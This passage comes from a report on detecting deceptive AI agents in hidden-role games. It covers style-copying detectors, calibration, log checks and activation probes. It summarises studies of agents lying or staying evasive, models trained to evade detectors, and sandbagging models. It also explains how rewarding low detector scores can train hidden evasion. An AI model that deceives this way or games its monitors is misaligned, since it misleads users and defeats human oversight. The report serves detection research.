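Most flagged players are now honest, although the detector recognizes copying as well as before. A clean result is also weaker evidence of honesty. The probability that an unflagged player is deceptive rises from 20/560 (about 4%) in the first case to 55/595 (about 9%) in the second, compared with 14% for a player picked at random.

The same calculation is shorter using odds. Before any flag, the odds that a player is deceptive are 1 to 6. If all deceptive players copy, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.10 = 8, which raises the odds to 8 to 6. If half copy, the detector flags deceptive players 45% of the time, so the ratio is 4.5 and the odds are 4.5 to 6.

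Whether 43% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged player. It is three times the accuracy of a random guess, so it would help a bystander choose whom to vote for. But a gaming site that banned every flagged account would ban more honest players than deceptive ones.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

An average false-alarm rate of 10% can hide large differences between players. Suppose one of the six honest players adapts strongly to others and gets flagged 35% of the time, while the other five get flagged 5% of the time. The average is still 10%, but that player receives 35 of every 60 false flags.

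The detector is most likely to wrongly flag honest players who adapt a lot to other people's style. Subtracting the average honest player's adaptation doesn't prevent this, because these players adapt more than average. Research on accommodation suggests that they may often be people with little standing in the group, since the less powerful speaker tends to adapt more. This is an inference, because those studies measured adaptation and didn't test a detector of copying. Comparing a suspect with her own earlier games would help. If she adapted just as much when she was a bystander, her adaptation in the current game is weak evidence of her role.

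The risk to people writing in a second language is also only an inference. They may borrow expressions from fluent players, which a detector would count as reuse, and their phrasing may change during a game as they learn. Results from existing authorship tools don't settle whether this risk is real. For example, the text messages and chats that Zeng and Nini used came from a collection made with native English speakers.

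*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* suggests that each model has its own preferences in words and phrases. Agents that share a model could therefore also be mistaken for copying each other. Measuring how their styles move, instead of how similar they are, should reduce the problem but may not remove it. Two copies of a model that read the same growing transcript might drift in the same direction, which would look as if one were following the other. No experiment has tested how often this happens.

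### Calibration and error rates

A detector is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often players are copying. For example, about 70% of the players to whom it gives a 70% probability should be copying. Calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. If one player in seven copies, a detector that gives every player a probability of 1/7 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which players are copying.

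Calibration also depends on the share of copiers among the players. Suppose half the players in the training games were copiers, and the classifier gives Ana an 80% probability of being one, or odds of 4 to 1. Since the odds in training were even, her messages have a likelihood ratio of 4. In a game where only one player in seven is a copier, the prior odds are 1 to 6, so her odds are 4 to 6 and the correct probability is 40%. Anyone who uses the detector in a new setting has to make this correction, or report the likelihood ratio and let whoever judges the case supply the base rate.

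A detector with a high AUC can still miss most deception when its false-alarm rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and checked whether their reports to the user were honest. They also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In runs by Gemini models, the probe for false statements had an AUC of 0.979, but with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 7 of 37 dishonest runs (18.9%). It caught 21 at a 2% rate and all 37 at 5%.

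Even these figures can't be compared directly, because the false-alarm rates are per turn and the detection rates are per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent across turns, a 1% rate per turn would mean at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest runs. The high AUC suggests that false alarms are concentrated in far fewer runs, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the rate per run.

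A test of a copying detector should therefore report separate rates for players, games and flags. The table shows how much these rates differ in the example where every deceptive player copies. The figures for whole games assume that errors are independent.

| What to report | Counted per | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Copiers flagged | player | 80% |
| Honest players flagged | player | 10% |
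| At least one honest player flagged | game | 47% |
| Copier flagged and nobody else | game | 43% |
| Nobody flagged | game | 11% |
| Flags that point to the deceptive player | flag | 57% |

The 10% applies to all of a player's comparisons together, so a detector that scores every pair has to meet it after correcting for the number of pairs. The report should also give separate rates for honest players who copy, deceptive players who don't, and any group likely to be falsely flagged.

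Small tests can't establish low error rates. If a detector flags none of 300 honest players, its true false positive rate could still be about 1%. Players in the same game also influence one another, so 300 players from 50 games provide less information than 300 from separate games. Resampling whole games when calculating the margin of error accounts for this.

### Agents that adapt to the detector

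A detector's error rates from a test apply only while agents keep writing as they did in that test. Once the detector is in use, developers may adapt their agents to it, or the agents may adapt to it during training without anyone intending it.

The most conspicuous signals, such as reused phrases, copied punctuation and sudden changes in style, would probably weaken first. Function words and sentence structure might stay useful for longer, since they seem harder for models to control. An agent that writes less like Carla to avoid detection should also find it harder to benefit from the trust she enjoys. But this helps the detector only if players respond to the same features that it measures. If a little of Carla's slang is enough to win votes, an agent can drop the rest of the imitation and still win them.

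Using the detector's score as a training reward is especially risky. Suppose training rewards an agent whenever the detector gives it a low score. The agent can earn the reward by no longer copying, or by copying in ways that the detector misses. Both earn the same reward, so training has no reason to favour the honest solution, and if copying also helps the agent win, training will favour the hidden kind. The low scores would then look like success. (The outcome isn't certain. A 2025 paper by Cundy and Gleave has the title *Preference learning with lie detectors can induce honesty or evasion*.)

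Research on machine-written text shows that a detector's performance can drop sharply when the writing style changes. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained language models to shift their writing style, and detectors lost between 5 and 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the type of text. One detector, Mage, caught 99% of machine texts at a 5% false-alarm rate before the models were trained this way, and fewer than 20% afterward.

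Measures of authorial style have held up better. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, trained three models to evade the detector FastDetectGPT. Its AUC on Reddit comments fell from 0.65 to 0.35, so it now usually rated machine text as more human than text written by people. The AUC of a detector based on style embeddings fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, and it was still 0.96 when the researchers trained the models to evade that detector instead.

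The style detector had an advantage because it could compare each text with 100 samples from the original model. A meaning-based detector given the same samples scored only 0.64 to 0.67, so the samples alone don't explain the result. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that avoiding a generic "machine" signal doesn't make a model write in any actual person's style.

They then built a stronger attack that imitates individual people, and it evaded every detector they tried when the detector was given only one text. Detection recovered when they averaged scores over several texts. Five were enough for blogs, but the attack on Reddit comments evaded detection with up to about 50. In Kao and colleagues' Mafia games, each language agent posted about 27 messages per game, so collecting 50 would take roughly two games. The comparison is rough because the detectors were used to distinguish machines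 from people rather than to identify whom an agent was copying.

The benefit of pooling should carry over, provided that the detector pools scores across games without obscuring the change within each game. Pooling helps only against agents that return under the same name. Suppose a cautious copier's excess similarity is on average only half a standard deviation higher than an honest player's. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the detector has a 22% chance of catching it from one game. Averaging over 16 games raises that to 76%, if the games are independent and the agent copies in all of them.

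### Claims, votes and movement

Other evidence can confirm a style flag or cast doubt on it. The most direct evidence is a claim that the game log contradicts. To check claims, Zhang and colleagues compare each report with what the agent had seen and done by then, and assume that it knows a result only from the following turn. They don't count honest failure as deception, and they record whether the agent later corrected itself. The same rules would keep a game checker from calling a crewmate a liar for not mentioning a body that nobody had found yet.

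Such log checks catch far more deception in some settings than in others. Across the nine models in *AgentDecept*, 343 of the 414 deceptive runs with an agreed type (83%) involved a false statement, 69 (17%) left out something important, and only 2 were evasive. In Milkowski and Weninger's Among Us games, agents deceived mainly through evasive wording, not outright lies. The comparison is rough because the studies used different definitions. Still, a log check is likely to find less in a hidden-role game, because an impostor in a meeting can stay vague, while an agent reporting on a finished task has to say whether it succeeded.

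Votes and movement don't depend on what a player says. In the Among Us games of Ahn and colleagues, some impostors reported their own kills or voted differently from how they had argued. Ordinary-looking behaviour, such as faking tasks, separated winning models from losing ones more clearly than anything else. This shows that such behaviour helps impostors win, not that it helps others catch them. The catalogue of these behaviours also comes from annotating impostors, so using a mismatch between votes and arguments as evidence would require knowing how often honest crewmates change their minds.

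### Probes inside the model

A probe may distinguish two players who write the same thing if their internal activations differ. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this in a text version of the game of the same name, with five crewmates and two impostors. The prompts gave the agents their roles and the rules, but no examples of how to deceive. Agents running on Llama 3.3 and Phi-4 played 400 games, and GPT-4o-mini rated each action for lying (here, saying something factually wrong) and for deception.

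The probes were logistic regressions on the 5,120-dimensional activations of Phi-4's middle layer. A probe trained on an existing dataset unrelated to the game reached an AUC of 0.99 for deception and 0.94 for lying. Probes trained on answers from a model told to act honest or dishonest scored above 0.95, even without access to the agent's written reasoning. The researchers also tried to make impostors more honest by changing their activations, but small changes had no effect and large ones made the agents talk nonsense.

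The probes' scores are impressive, but it is unclear what the probes detect. The deception label almost always matched the agent's role, which every agent's prompt stated. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that the model is playing an impostor, whether or not the current message deceives anyone. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the probes might work for such uninteresting reasons, and they saw the probes react to harmless uses of words like "suspicion". Anyone who can read an agent's activations during a game can usually also read its prompt, which already gives the role. The probes are therefore more valuable as preparation for settings where no prompt reveals who is deceiving whom.

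In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem by labelling statements rather than roles. They trained probes to detect statements that the model itself takes to be false, using up to 152,980 transcripts, including some from deception games run with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's software.

In one test by Hollinsworth and colleagues, two altered versions of a model denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it, much as a mafioso and a bystander might both write "I'm a bystander". With the written reasoning removed, no reader could tell the denials apart. A probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones. At those rates, with one liar among seven players, a flag would be correct about 84% of the time. Results were weaker for some other hidden goals, with AUCs of 0.81, 0.83 and 0.63 in the three worst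 cases out of eight. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. Because their probes target falsehoods, an impostor who misleads with true or vague statements could go undetected.

Even a successful probe can be hard to trust. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looked for models that were deliberately underperforming. Probes were arguably their most successful method in one phase and correctly pointed to one such model. But the probes failed on another model, and the auditors struggled to decide how much to trust them.

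No probe has been trained to detect copied style. The ones described here could flag an impostor who copies nobody and clear a crewmate who copies Carla just to fit in. The methods also differ in the access they require:

| Evidence | Access needed | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Public messages, ideally from several games | Deceivers who copy nobody |
| Claims checked against the log | Full record of events (players know only what they saw) | Vague or uncheckable statements |
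| Votes and movement | Individual votes and players' positions | Deceivers who behave normally |
| Probe on the player's own model | The model's activations, so open weights or the developer's help | Misleading statements that are true |
| Probe on another model that reads the transcript | The transcript and any open model | Anything the transcript doesn't reveal |

Zhang and colleagues used the method in the last row. They replayed the Gemini transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. This needs no access to the suspect, but it can't distinguish two players whose transcripts are identical.

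### Combining the evidence

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied if the pieces of evidence are independent among deceptive players and also among honest ones. Take the game in which half of the deceptive players copy, so that a style flag has a ratio of 4.5. Suppose the log also contradicts Ana's alibi, and that this happens to 30% of deceptive players and to 3% of honest ones, who sometimes misremember. That ratio is 10, and the combined odds that she is deceptive are

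$$\frac{1}{6}\times 4.5\times 10 = 7.5$$

or a probability of 88%. Both ratios have to concern the same question. The ratio of 8 from the first calculation compares copiers with honest players, while the contradicted alibi bears on whether Ana is deceptive. Multiplying 8 by 10 would wrongly assume that every deceptive player copies.

Now suppose there is no contradicted alibi, but two style embeddings both flag Ana. Multiplying 4.5 by 4.5 would give a probability of 77%. But the embeddings read the same messages and will often make the same mistakes. The ratio for the second flag has to take the first into account:

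$$\frac{P(\text{second flag} \mid \text{first flag, deceptive})}{P(\text{second flag} \mid \text{first flag, honest})}$$

If the second embedding agrees with 90% of the first one's correct flags and 70% of its false ones, it is only about 1.3 times as likely to agree with a correct flag as with a false one. Its agreement then raises the probability that a flag is correct from 43% to 49%. If the two embeddings always agree, the probability stays at 43%.

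Flagging a player whenever any one of several detectors reacts can make detection worse. The detectors' false alarms add up, so the combination needs stricter thresholds to keep the same false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues combined their probe for false statements with separate probes for concealment and evasive wording. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the combination caught 14 of 39 deceptive runs, while the probe for false statements alone had caught 21 of 37. The two extra probes had little to detect here, so they did not make up for the stricter thresholds.

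Evidence can also become dependent during the game. If the players see that a detector has flagged Ana and then vote against her, their votes repeat the flag and shouldn't count as further evidence. Nor should accusations that players pick up from one another. Votes cast before anyone saw the flag are more useful, although the players may have reacted to the same change in her writing as the detector did.

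The safest way to combine scores is to train one model, such as a logistic regression, on all of them together. If two style measures mostly repeat each other, the model can learn from past games to give them less weight. This requires games in which researchers know the roles and have every kind of evidence for the same players. The final probabilities still need a calibration check on games not used for training.
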